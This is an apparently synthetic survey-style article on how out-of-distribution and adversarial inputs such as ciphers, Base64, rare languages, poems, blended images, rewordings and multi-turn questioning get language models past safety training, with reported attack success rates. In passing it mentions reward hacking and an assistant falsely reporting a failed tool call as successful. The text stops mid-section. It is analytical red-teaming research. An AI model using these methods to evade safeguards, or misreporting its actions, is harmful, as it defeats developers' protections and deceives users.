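# Out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs as causes of unsafe language model behaviour

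## What do "out-of-distribution", "adversarial" and "unsafe" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into chat assistants, and before release they train them to refuse or redirect harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. This safety training usually works, but it can fail in odd ways. In 2023, for example, a leading model would refuse a request in plain English and then answer the same request written in a simple code.

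One explanation of such failures is that something about the input caused them. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike anything in the model's safety training, and adversarial if somebody built it to make the model fail. Many discussions treat these as the same thing, though an input can easily be one without the other. The failures may instead come from a conflict in training, which rewards the model both for following instructions and for refusing some of them, or from harmful material in the training data.

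Unsafe output is output that developers trained a model to avoid because it could cause harm. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls much the same thing "restricted behaviors". What counts as unsafe depends on the developer, since one company may forbid what another allows. It also includes more than answers to forbidden questions. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, including deceiving users about the use of tools.

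Test sets do not always match the definition of "unsafe". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a request for tips on adult dating apps in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. They judged that answering one of the set's ten prompts on political activity would clearly breach OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A model that answers a harmless prompt has not failed. Hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible but false statement, is a different failure from unsafe behaviour, because a model can be unsafe without saying anything false.

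### Three distributions of text

A distribution here is a set of possible inputs together with how often each kind occurs. Three distributions matter for a chat assistant.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it taken from the web. Safety training comes later and uses far less text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish their data, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in everything grouped under post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Safety examples are only part of the post-training data.

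The deployment distribution is whatever people actually send to the model. Nobody designs it, and it changes over time. Williams and colleagues sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Rates of misbehaviour often changed more during a single release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) during that time.

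Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so an input can be familiar from pretraining but absent from safety training. The standard example is Base64, a common way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered harmful requests written in Base64 that it did not answer in plain text. They suggest that large models learn the encoding during pretraining, while safety training probably contains nothing so unnatural. They call this failure mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's abilities extend to a kind of input but its safety training does not. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the commercial models they tested, so they inferred the gap in safety training from the same behaviour they use it to explain.

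### Out-of-distribution relative to what?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the inputs in a particular training set, so a claim that an input is OOD is incomplete unless it specifies the set. The Base64 request is OOD for safety training but not for pretraining.

The glossary of NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines OOD data more loosely, as data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions. By that definition, every conversation with a released chatbot is OOD, because it happens after training ends. Being OOD in this sense therefore cannot explain why only a few conversations go wrong.

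An input also isn't OOD merely because its exact words never occurred in training. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) searched text for word sequences that did not occur in the training corpora of several models. Most sequences of five or more words in the models' own writing were new. In held-out human text from one corpus, 31% of three-word sequences were new, and at five words the human text was more novel than the models'. The corpora were small by present standards, but new word sequences are plainly normal in language, and models routinely handle them.

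Ordinary sentences are hard to classify as OOD for a model trained on much of the internet, because the corpus very likely contains something close to any of them. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs as having become blurry for this reason.

Researchers who want inputs that are clearly OOD therefore construct them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories with essentially no spelling mistakes, and then added typos to the test stories, which made the typos OOD by construction. The drawback is that this is a toy model and typos are a trivial kind of OOD input.

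Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to safety in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They study guard models, separate classifiers that label a conversation safe or unsafe. They trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations, deliberately leaving out seven types of failure, and then tested on those seven. They acknowledge that the test conversations are not all OOD for pretraining, but argue that a model learns which behaviour is acceptable mostly from later training, so OOD should be judged against the later training set. This assumption is reasonable, and the whole input-based explanation depends on it.

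Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial chatbot's safety training set, so they use proxies to estimate how unfamiliar an input is. These include perplexity (how improbable a text is according to a language model) and the distance between the model's internal activations on a new input and on known ones.

### Adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

An adversarial input is one that someone chose or built to make the model fail. The definition depends on where the input came from, whatever it looks like. NIST describes an example that involves a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages rather than a language model. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had mostly just cropped, masked or blurred an image.

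NIST's own glossary defines "adversarial example" more narrowly, as a modified input that does induce misbehaviour. This report has to count failed attempts too, because otherwise every adversarial input would succeed by definition and there would be no success rate to measure.

A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who wants an answer to a prompt P and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. They distinguish jailbreaks from the adversarial examples in older research, mostly on image classifiers, which cause errors such as labelling a cat as a lorry. A jailbroken model can give accurate criminal advice, using an ability that its developers wanted it to withhold.

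Whether an input is OOD depends on the training set, and whether it is adversarial depends on the sender, so all four combinations occur. In the table, "familiar" means similar to what safety training covers.

| | Nobody is attacking | Somebody is attacking |
|---|---|---|
| **OOD for safety training** | In the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, tool calls always succeed in the training data. In a test conversation a call fails, and the assistant tells the user that it worked. | Wei and colleagues encode a harmful request in Base64. |
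| **Familiar** | Williams and colleagues measured "calculator hacking" by GPT-5.4 in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, at 35.2 cases per 100,000. | Chouldechova and colleagues send a plain request again and again until one of the sampled answers complies. |

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by a route its developers did not intend. The conversations behind it seem familiar because they are everyday ones, but Williams and colleagues drew them from general traffic and did not compare them with a safety training set. OOD inputs are also often harmless. Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili, where the only danger is a false alarm from an oversensitive monitor.

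### Average risk and worst-case risk

How dangerous a model is depends on who picks the inputs. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives an unsafe output on input x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability, and estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. It is often small without being zero, even for queries that a model nearly always refuses. Write D(x) for the share of deployment inputs that are x, and A for the set of inputs an attacker may choose. Then:

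average risk = the sum over all x of D(x) × p(x)

worst-case risk = the largest p(x) for any x in A

These adapt two formulas for classifiers that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) gave in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They argued that a model can do well on average and still do arbitrarily badly on a particular input. Their worst case covers only inputs that the data distribution could produce, but an attacker can also type things no ordinary user would.

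The average risk over harmful requests can be much lower than the risk from an attacker. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of harmful requests arrive in some rare form, and that the model fails on 30% of these and 0.1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 harmful requests, the 1,000 in the rare form produce 300 unsafe outputs and the other 99,000 produce 99. The total is 399, so the average risk is about 0.4%, and about three quarters of the unsafe outputs come from the rare form. An attacker who has discovered the rare form uses only that form, and succeeds 30% of the time.

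So failure rates of 0.4% and 30% are both correct for the same model. Even the 30% may understate the worst case, because it is an average over the rare form, and some wordings within that form may cause failures more often than others. In general, nobody can compute a worst-case risk, because nobody can search every input. The best known attack gives only a lower bound. Uesato and colleagues showed how misleading a weak attack can be. One defended image classifier had kept 75% accuracy under the attack in its original evaluation, but their stronger attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

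In this example, a tester who draws 100 harmful requests at random will see no failures about two times in three. With 1,000 requests, at least one failure is nearly certain (about 98%). Jones and colleagues stress that a model can therefore pass its tests and fail after release even when both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, because deployment involves far more inputs. An unexpected failure after release is thus poor evidence by itself that the input was OOD.

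Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an unsafe output. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the name is misleading, because the rate counts requests that eventually get an answer and gives little information about how many attempts that took. They found a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first had 392 sampled answers per request and the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

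They then ran the 160 prompts mentioned earlier, unaltered, on Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled fifty answers to each at a setting that makes the output more random. At least one answer complied for 83% of the prompts, close to the 88% reported for the strongest jailbreak in the study that supplied them. Some of these prompts were harmless, so 83% overstates the danger, but the result suggests that a good part of the success credited to clever jailbreaks comes from repeated attempts. In the invented example, ten independent tries would raise the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once from 30% to 97%.

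Another model usually judges which outputs are unsafe. When unsafe outputs are rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber them. If a judge caught every unsafe output from the invented model but wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones, the measured average would be about 1.4% instead of 0.4%, while the 30% rate under attack would hardly change.

### Data quality and data coverage

The rival explanation, that the training data cause the unsafe behaviour, can be tested only if data quality is separated from data coverage. Data quality is whether the data contain false, harmful or wrongly labelled material. Data coverage is which kinds of input the data include, regardless of how good each example is.

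*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses preference data, in which each prompt comes with two responses and training makes the "chosen" one more likely relative to the "rejected" one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used safety dataset, an automatic judge rated 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe, because "chosen" meant only the safer of the two and often both were harmful. In a second dataset, HH-RLHF, the judge rated 87.2% of the rejected responses safe, because the label recorded helpfulness. These are faults in data quality, at least for anyone who uses the labels to teach refusal.

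After filtering out the faulty pairs, Kumar and colleagues tested their models on three outside collections of harmful prompts, which they class as OOD and which cover subjects such as illegal activity, malware and biosecurity. Filtering only removes examples, so it could not extend the training set's coverage to new kinds of prompt.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a dataset, so "the input was OOD" and "the data lacked coverage" describe the same fact. Attributing a failure to the OOD input is therefore the same explanation as attributing it to the gap in the data. A competing explanation is that the data did cover this kind of input, but the model learned the wrong behaviour from it.

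### What would count as evidence of a cause

In the invented example, the rare form accounts for three quarters of the failures, but its rarity may not have caused any of them. The form might also be longer or harder to recognise as harmful, or it might contain an instruction that conflicts with refusing. Two kinds of experiment can distinguish these explanations.

Wei and colleagues held the model fixed and changed the input. Their attack set rules for how GPT-4 could word its reply, and GPT-4 complied with a range of harmful requests. When they inverted the rules and left the rest of the prompt alone, it complied with none of the requests in the dataset. The two versions are about equally strange as text, so strangeness alone cannot explain the difference. For this attack, the result favours the explanation that instruction-following competes with refusal.

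Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison on ordinary traffic. Their forecast of calculator hacking by GPT-5.4, based on older conversations, was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, they ran GPT-5.4 on older and newer conversations under the same test conditions. The change in conversations alone would have made forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. However, they studied a mild shift, from one release of ChatGPT to the next, so their result is weak evidence about inputs as unusual as Base64.

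Changing only the input is a limited test of the OOD explanation, because encoding a request makes it longer and harder to read as well as unfamiliar, and any of these changes could cause the failure. Separating them requires changing the training data and holding the input fixed. Researchers can train two models that differ only in their safety data, adding encoded requests for one and the same quantity of plain-language data for the other, then send both the same encoded request. If only the model without encoded examples complies, missing coverage caused the failure. The same design can test data quality if one model's data contains bad labels instead of lacking a form of request. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, which varies the training data of models in an artificial medical world and keeps the training settings fixed.

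Outsiders can run the first sort of experiment on any public chatbot. The second requires control of the training, so researchers outside the large companies mostly run it on small or open models. Applying their results to the leading commercial systems requires assuming that those systems learn to refuse in the same way.

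## Does safety training fail on forms of request it did not cover?

The mismatched generalisation hypothesis predicts that a model will answer a request it would refuse in plain English if the request comes in a code, a rare language or a picture that the model can read. Wei and colleagues proposed it in 2023 together with a rival hypothesis, competing objectives. Under that hypothesis, safety training may well cover the request, but the model's training to follow instructions and continue text fluently outweighs its training to refuse.

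### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They started with 32 requests that the developers regarded as harmful. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They tried 30 attack methods, with the unmodified requests as a control. They then ran the three most effective methods on 317 further requests written by GPT-4, none of which GPT-4 or Claude would answer in unmodified form. The team did not look at this second set until they had collected the data, so they could not have tuned the attacks to it.

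They labelled every reply by hand as a refusal, as harmful and on topic, or as unclear. Replies to a misread request counted as unclear. They did not grade the harmful replies for accuracy. Each model gave its single most probable reply, so repeated sampling did not inflate the rates.

| Change to the 32 requests | GPT-4, harmful | Claude v1.3, harmful | GPT-3.5, harmful | GPT-3.5, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
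| None (control) | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Request and reply both in Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% | 91% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% | 0% | 91% |
| Forced agreeable opening | 22% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Forced neutral opening | 6% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Rules that forbid refusal wording | 25% | 16% | 28% | 0% |
| The same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
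| Strongest combination on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% | 3% | 97% |

### How ability can open a gap

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests in Base64, compared with 3% of those in plain English. GPT-3.5 did no worse in Base64 than in plain English, but only because it could not read the encoding. It also failed a harmless question about unicorns in Base64. Safety training therefore needed to cover Base64 for GPT-4, which had learned to read it, but not for GPT-3.5.

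Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not fix the problem by itself, because each new ability adds a kind of request that safety training has to cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a weaker model cannot screen Base64 messages for harmful content if it cannot decode them.

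The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in safety training as well as ability. Other attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. The strongest role-play attack, in which the model plays an immoral character, worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4.

The two partial versions of the Base64 attack also fit the hypothesis poorly. Encoding only the request got harmful answers to three of the 32 requests, compared with one for the control, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the effect appeared only when the reply was in Base64 too. Wei and colleagues suggest that the first words of a model's reply help steer it towards refusing, and that encoding the reply interferes with this. If so, the Base64 attack, the standard example of an OOD input, works largely because its output is unusual.

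Other odd spellings did little on GPT-4. Removing the vowels worked 16% of the time, and replacing letters with similar-looking symbols worked 9% of the time. Asking for an encyclopaedia article on the harmful topic, which looks quite ordinary, worked 38% of the time.

### Conflicts that need no unfamiliar input

The forced opening illustrates competing objectives. The attacker asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase and then answer the harmful request. The instruction about the opening is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it. After that phrase, the model's pretraining makes a refusal unlikely, because in ordinary text people who have just agreed enthusiastically rarely refuse in the next sentence. Instructions that forbid apologies and other refusal wording work similarly, by making the usual first words of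 a refusal less likely.

These requests are in plain English and can ask for something the developers trained the model to refuse, so the input need not be unfamiliar. The control versions support this, since an instruction to start with a neutral opening is about as unusual as one to start with an agreeable opening but worked much less often. On GPT-4, the agreeable opening worked on seven requests and the neutral one on two, which is too few to rule out chance, but the difference was larger on GPT-3.5. The rules worked on eight requests on GPT-4, and their control version worked on none. The agreeable opening never worked on Claude, so the conflict does not always lead to an unsafe answer.

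Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods GPT-4 built on, was trained to produce answers that people preferred. Its objective also included a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model's word probabilities and a term for predicting pretraining text. Safety training with this kind of objective already involves a tradeoff between refusal and fluency, and adding more examples does not remove it.

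### Combined methods and the missing training data

The most successful attacks combined methods of both types. On the 317 held-out requests, the strongest combination succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude. An attacker who could choose among 28 attacks for each request succeeded on all 32 original requests, though that figure allows many attempts per request.

High success rates for combined attacks are poor evidence about which mechanism causes the failures. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) nevertheless treats them as a test of mismatched generalisation, because a model may resist two attacks separately but fail when they occur together if the combination is further from its training. But adding an attack can also add an instruction that conflicts with refusing, or make the request harder to follow.

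Claude v1.3's results give somewhat better support to the idea that coverage matters. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play, and attacks that relied only on role play never worked on it, though several other forms of attack did. The training apparently protected the model against the form it covered but not against the others.

The main weakness of the 2023 study is that Wei and colleagues had not seen the safety training data. For example, they list requests for the content of a particular encyclopaedia website as mismatched generalisation because they suppose that safety training never mentioned the site. If the attack had failed, one could equally have supposed that the training did cover the site, so the attack's success does not test the hypothesis. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a training set they know, as in the benchmark by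 Feng and colleagues.

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, define these weaknesses more exactly. They attribute competing objectives to overlap between helpful and harmful responses in the safety data, and mismatched generalisation to pretraining text that extends beyond those data. They add a third weakness, lack of robustness, for harmful subjects that the safety data cover too thinly. Thin coverage and no coverage look the same to an outsider, because in both cases the model refuses the plain request but answers a changed version of it.

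### Ciphers since 2023

The 2023 percentages come from models that are now obsolete, but better models can read more codes, as predicted. In 2023, 62% of GPT-4's replies to requests in ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, were unclear. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five later models to decrypt texts in nine ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.99 out of 1 on a similar letter-shift cipher and 0.98 on Morse code.

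All five failed on Bacon's cipher, which is simple but rare and makes a text nearly eight times as long in tokens. Maskey and colleagues conclude that models can decode only the ciphers that occur in their pretraining data, but this no longer seems right. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that uses permutations of the alphabet, which some models can now follow from the prompt alone. An attacker can invent a new permutation each time, so the cipher need not occur in the pretraining data.

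Maskey and colleagues also found that refusal carries over, at least in part, to encoded text. With the letter-shift cipher, Claude reproduced 99% of harmless texts exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions. For GPT-4o the figures were 90% and 76%. The task was only to decrypt the text, so the researchers count the shortfall as excessive refusal. The shortfall is still evidence against a strong form of mismatched generalisation, in which encoding a request disables safety training entirely. The harmless and harmful texts also differed in other ways, so the smaller gap for GPT-4o may have little to do with refusal.

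*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* hypothesises that when a task is both unfamiliar and hard enough, the model still follows its training to be helpful but bypasses its training to refuse. If so, an unfamiliar code that is easy to read should produce fewer unsafe responses than a difficult one. Encoding usually makes a request both less familiar and harder to read, so a high attack success rate is consistent with this explanation and with one based on unfamiliarity alone.

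The clearest recent evidence on model ability comes from Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to five Claude models. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. However, they measured how accurately the models answered science questions under each jailbreak, so the results don't show whether the stronger models also refused less.

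### Low-resource languages

Translation is a more natural test than encryption because the request remains an ordinary sentence. Low-resource languages are those in which little text exists, and researchers often define them as languages that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Models learn these languages to some extent in pretraining, but safety training focuses on English.

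Translating a harmful request used to be a very effective way to get a model to answer it. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests in Kiswahili. They ran a similar test on seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, using 47 well-translated requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 had a harmful-answer rate above 10%, with 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili. Language had no statistically significant effect on whether a reply was harmful, but 47 requests are too few to rule out a modest effect.

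Small open models still refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Khmer. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so they were not simply refusing all difficult inputs. The gap also varied between models, with Gemma 2 refusing 70% of harmful low-resource requests and Qwen2.5 refusing 29%.

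The findings for larger models conflict. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark of West African languages, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. But *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash understood Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well and that attacks in those languages rarely succeeded. *LSR* used only 14 requests per language, so its percentages are rough. It also counted refusals, and a reply that does not refuse may still be harmless.

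When a model barely understands a language, its refusal rate can make safety training look either less or more effective than it is. In the Yoruba study, two Llama models and the multilingual model Aya 101 never refused a Yoruba prompt, but their low rates of harm often came from not understanding the request. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but 96.2% of these "refusals" were of low quality, and the model often had not engaged with the prompt at all.

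*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured comprehension by asking models to summarise the harmful goal in English. Models of 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals written in English but 10% to 48% of those in four lower-resource languages. On average, they gave harmful answers less often in those languages (52.7%) than in English (64.3%). An audit of 200 harmless replies in Chinese and Hindi classed only 40% as real refusals.

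For this reason, *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark of African languages, recommends reporting off-target replies alongside successful jailbreaks. It found that off-target replies became more common in African languages even when the prompts were harmless.

Marx and Dunaiski found a similar effect in attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages. The English conversations produced harmful replies 73% of the time, but the machine-translated isiXhosa versions did so only 46% of the time. If unfamiliarity with the language were the main cause, the isiXhosa rate should have been higher. When native speakers corrected the translations and continued the conversations themselves, the isiXhosa rate rose to 58%. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the rise to better translation, but the English rate also rose by 15 points, even though those conversations had no translation to correct. Much of the increase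 probably came from people adapting to the model's replies.

The evidence on languages therefore supports mismatched generalisation in small open models, because their refusal rates fall much more than weaker comprehension alone would probably cause. In the commercial models of 2024 and 2025, the difference in refusal rates between languages had mostly disappeared for single translated requests.

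### Verse and code

Rewriting a harmful request as a poem can defeat safety training in models that handle translation well. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) took 1,200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each into a poem. They sent both versions once to 25 models. Three open models, including DeepSeek-R1, classified the replies as safe or unsafe by vote. The share of unsafe replies was 8% for the prose requests and 43% for the poems.

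The effect varied widely between companies. Verse raised the rate by 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models, 7 for OpenAI's, 57 for Google's and 62 for DeepSeek's. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on verse than on prose.

Pretraining data contains a lot of poetry, so all these models could presumably read verse, and the differences between them probably come from how the companies trained or filtered for safety. This fits the idea that some companies have closed a coverage gap, but Bisconti and colleagues had no access to the safety data. They also did not separate the effect of metre from that of metaphor, which can conceal the request. A poem may succeed because safety training never covered verse or because the harm is harder to spot, and rewording a request in ordinary prose might have some of the same effect.

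Within some families, the smaller models were safer. The rate of unsafe responses to verse was 6.1% for GPT-5, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem, as GPT-3.5 did with Base64, but they did not test this.

The evidence on requests written as code is more limited. Maskey and colleagues cite success rates of up to 88% on GPT models for two attacks from 2024, one of which presents the request as a code-completion task. That attack also encrypts the request, so its success is weak evidence that the code format itself gets past safety training. Measurements inside the model are a more direct way to study requests written as code.

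### Images and video

Models that accept pictures give attackers many more forms of request to try. In *Playing the Fool*, Jeong, Bae and colleagues (2025) blended harmful pictures with unrelated ones and obtained unsafe answers from GPT-4V for 63% of requests about bombs or explosives. They argue that blended inputs fall outside the safety training data, which makes the model less certain that the request is malicious.

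*Playing the Fool* did not compare its blended pictures with any safety training data, and says only that such inputs "may fall outside" it. It measured uncertainty by asking the model to score the input, according to the *Supplementary Material for Playing the Fool* (2025). Blended pictures are also harder to recognise, which could explain both the uncertainty and the unsafe answers. The attack also tries many blends of each picture, so some of its success may come from repeated attempts.

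*Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Shuffle Inconsistency* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this objection. It reports that models can understand harmful text and images after shuffling but refuse them less reliably. If models still understand the shuffled input, illegibility cannot fully explain why they fail to refuse it.

Results for video are similar. *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video Driven Prompting* (2026) finds that models refuse more often when a video's frames are identical than when they vary, and that they process identical-frame videos more like still images. The paper's attack worked on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, among others. The difference in refusals would be expected if safety training had covered still images better than video, but varied frames may also distract models from the harmful content.

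### Whether the answer is any use

An attack that gets past a refusal may still produce a worthless answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that older automatic graders greatly overstated the success of jailbreaks compared with human judges. One reason was that jailbreaks that got past safety training also tended to make the model less capable.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce a model's accuracy. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, where they could check the answers. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A high attack success rate can therefore exaggerate the danger, especially when the request is elaborately disguised.

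This protection is weaker in more capable models. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbroken Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score on science benchmarks, while jailbroken Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. The losses were larger on questions that require reasoning than on those that mostly require recall. Longer disguises led to larger losses, but perplexity, a common proxy for how unfamiliar an input is, did not help predict the losses once they had accounted for length. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks degrading a model's answers when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

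## Do ordinary rewordings of a harmful request also succeed?

Ciphers, rare languages and poems look unusual, so safety training plausibly never covered them. The OOD explanation is harder to apply to plain English. If a model refuses a harmful request but answers an ordinary rewording of it, either safety training covers much less of normal English than expected, or something other than unfamiliarity causes the failure.

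### Rewording a refused request

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) started with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of misuse, such as fraud and malware. For each request, language models wrote about 1,000 plain paraphrases and about 1,000 related questions. The related questions drew on details that a harmful answer might contain, so they could differ more from the original request. The instructions for writing them did not mention getting past a refusal.

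| | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered unsafely when asked once, unaltered | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 35% |
| Requests answered unsafely at least once in 100 unaltered tries | 3% | 3% | 2% | 40% | 70% |
| Requests for which at least one paraphrase worked | 67% | 68% | 53% | 92% | 91% |
| Requests for which at least one related question worked | 89% | 89% | 91% | 99% | 97% |
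| Average share of paraphrases that worked | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 26% | 36% |
| Average share of related questions that worked | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 12% | 9.5% |

GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests, but for 89 of them at least one related question got an unsafe answer. In a talk about the work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) gives the figure as over 90%. Only about 36 in every 1,000 related questions got an unsafe answer, so neither figure is the rate at which GPT-4o complies with reworded requests. A user who reworded a refused request once would very rarely succeed.

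Because repeated tries inflate such counts, Chouldechova and colleagues advise comparing them with repeated sampling of the unaltered request. Addepalli and colleagues did this, but they compared 100 repeats with 1,000 rewordings. Their other figures allow a fairer comparison, using an estimate for 100 rewordings. For 68 of the requests, at least ten of the 1,000 related questions worked on GPT-4o. For each of these requests, a random 100 of the questions would include a success at least about 65% of the time, so 100 tries would be enough for at least about 44 requests. The same calculation for plain paraphrases gives about 25. Repeating the original wording 100 times was enough for three, so rewording works on GPT-4o for many more requests than repetition does.

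It is easier to get unsafe answers from older models, sometimes without rewording the request at all. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, and a judge model found at least one unsafe answer to half of them. They also tested an attack that repeatedly rephrases a request, on three open models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful on 88% of requests, while a stricter judge counted 23%.

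Addepalli and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their judge. On 300 human-labelled examples, it agreed with the majority label 85% of the time and marked 10.5% of the safe answers as unsafe. That false alarm rate is higher than the 3.6% of related questions that worked on GPT-4o, so judging errors could account for many of the successes. The judge seems to classify plain refusals correctly, since only three of the original requests received any unsafe verdicts when each was repeated 100 times. Rewording probably produces many harmless answers on harmful-sounding subjects, which are harder to judge.

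The related questions look like normal English. Addepalli and colleagues used a Gemma 2 model to score the least probable five-word stretch of each prompt, with scores closer to zero meaning more probable text. The average was −48 for the original requests, −55 for the related questions and −145 for an attack that appends gibberish. Deleting words not found in a dictionary, or swapping words for synonyms, cut the success rate of three older attacks on GPT-3.5 to 21% or less. The related questions still worked for at least 84% of requests after the same changes, so their success does not depend on odd text.

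Results for a newer model are similar. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o each refused more than 94% of the time overall, yet about a third of the prompts they refused had at least one variation that succeeded. Success depended heavily on the subject, as variations often led the models to write ransom notes but never executable malware.

### Harmless-looking questions over several turns

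A user can also approach a harmful subject gradually. In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model plan conversations that start with a person, organisation or object connected to a harmful subject and move towards the harmful details in up to five questions. They made three conversations for each request in HarmBench, another public test set. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 against the original request, and only a 5 counted as success.

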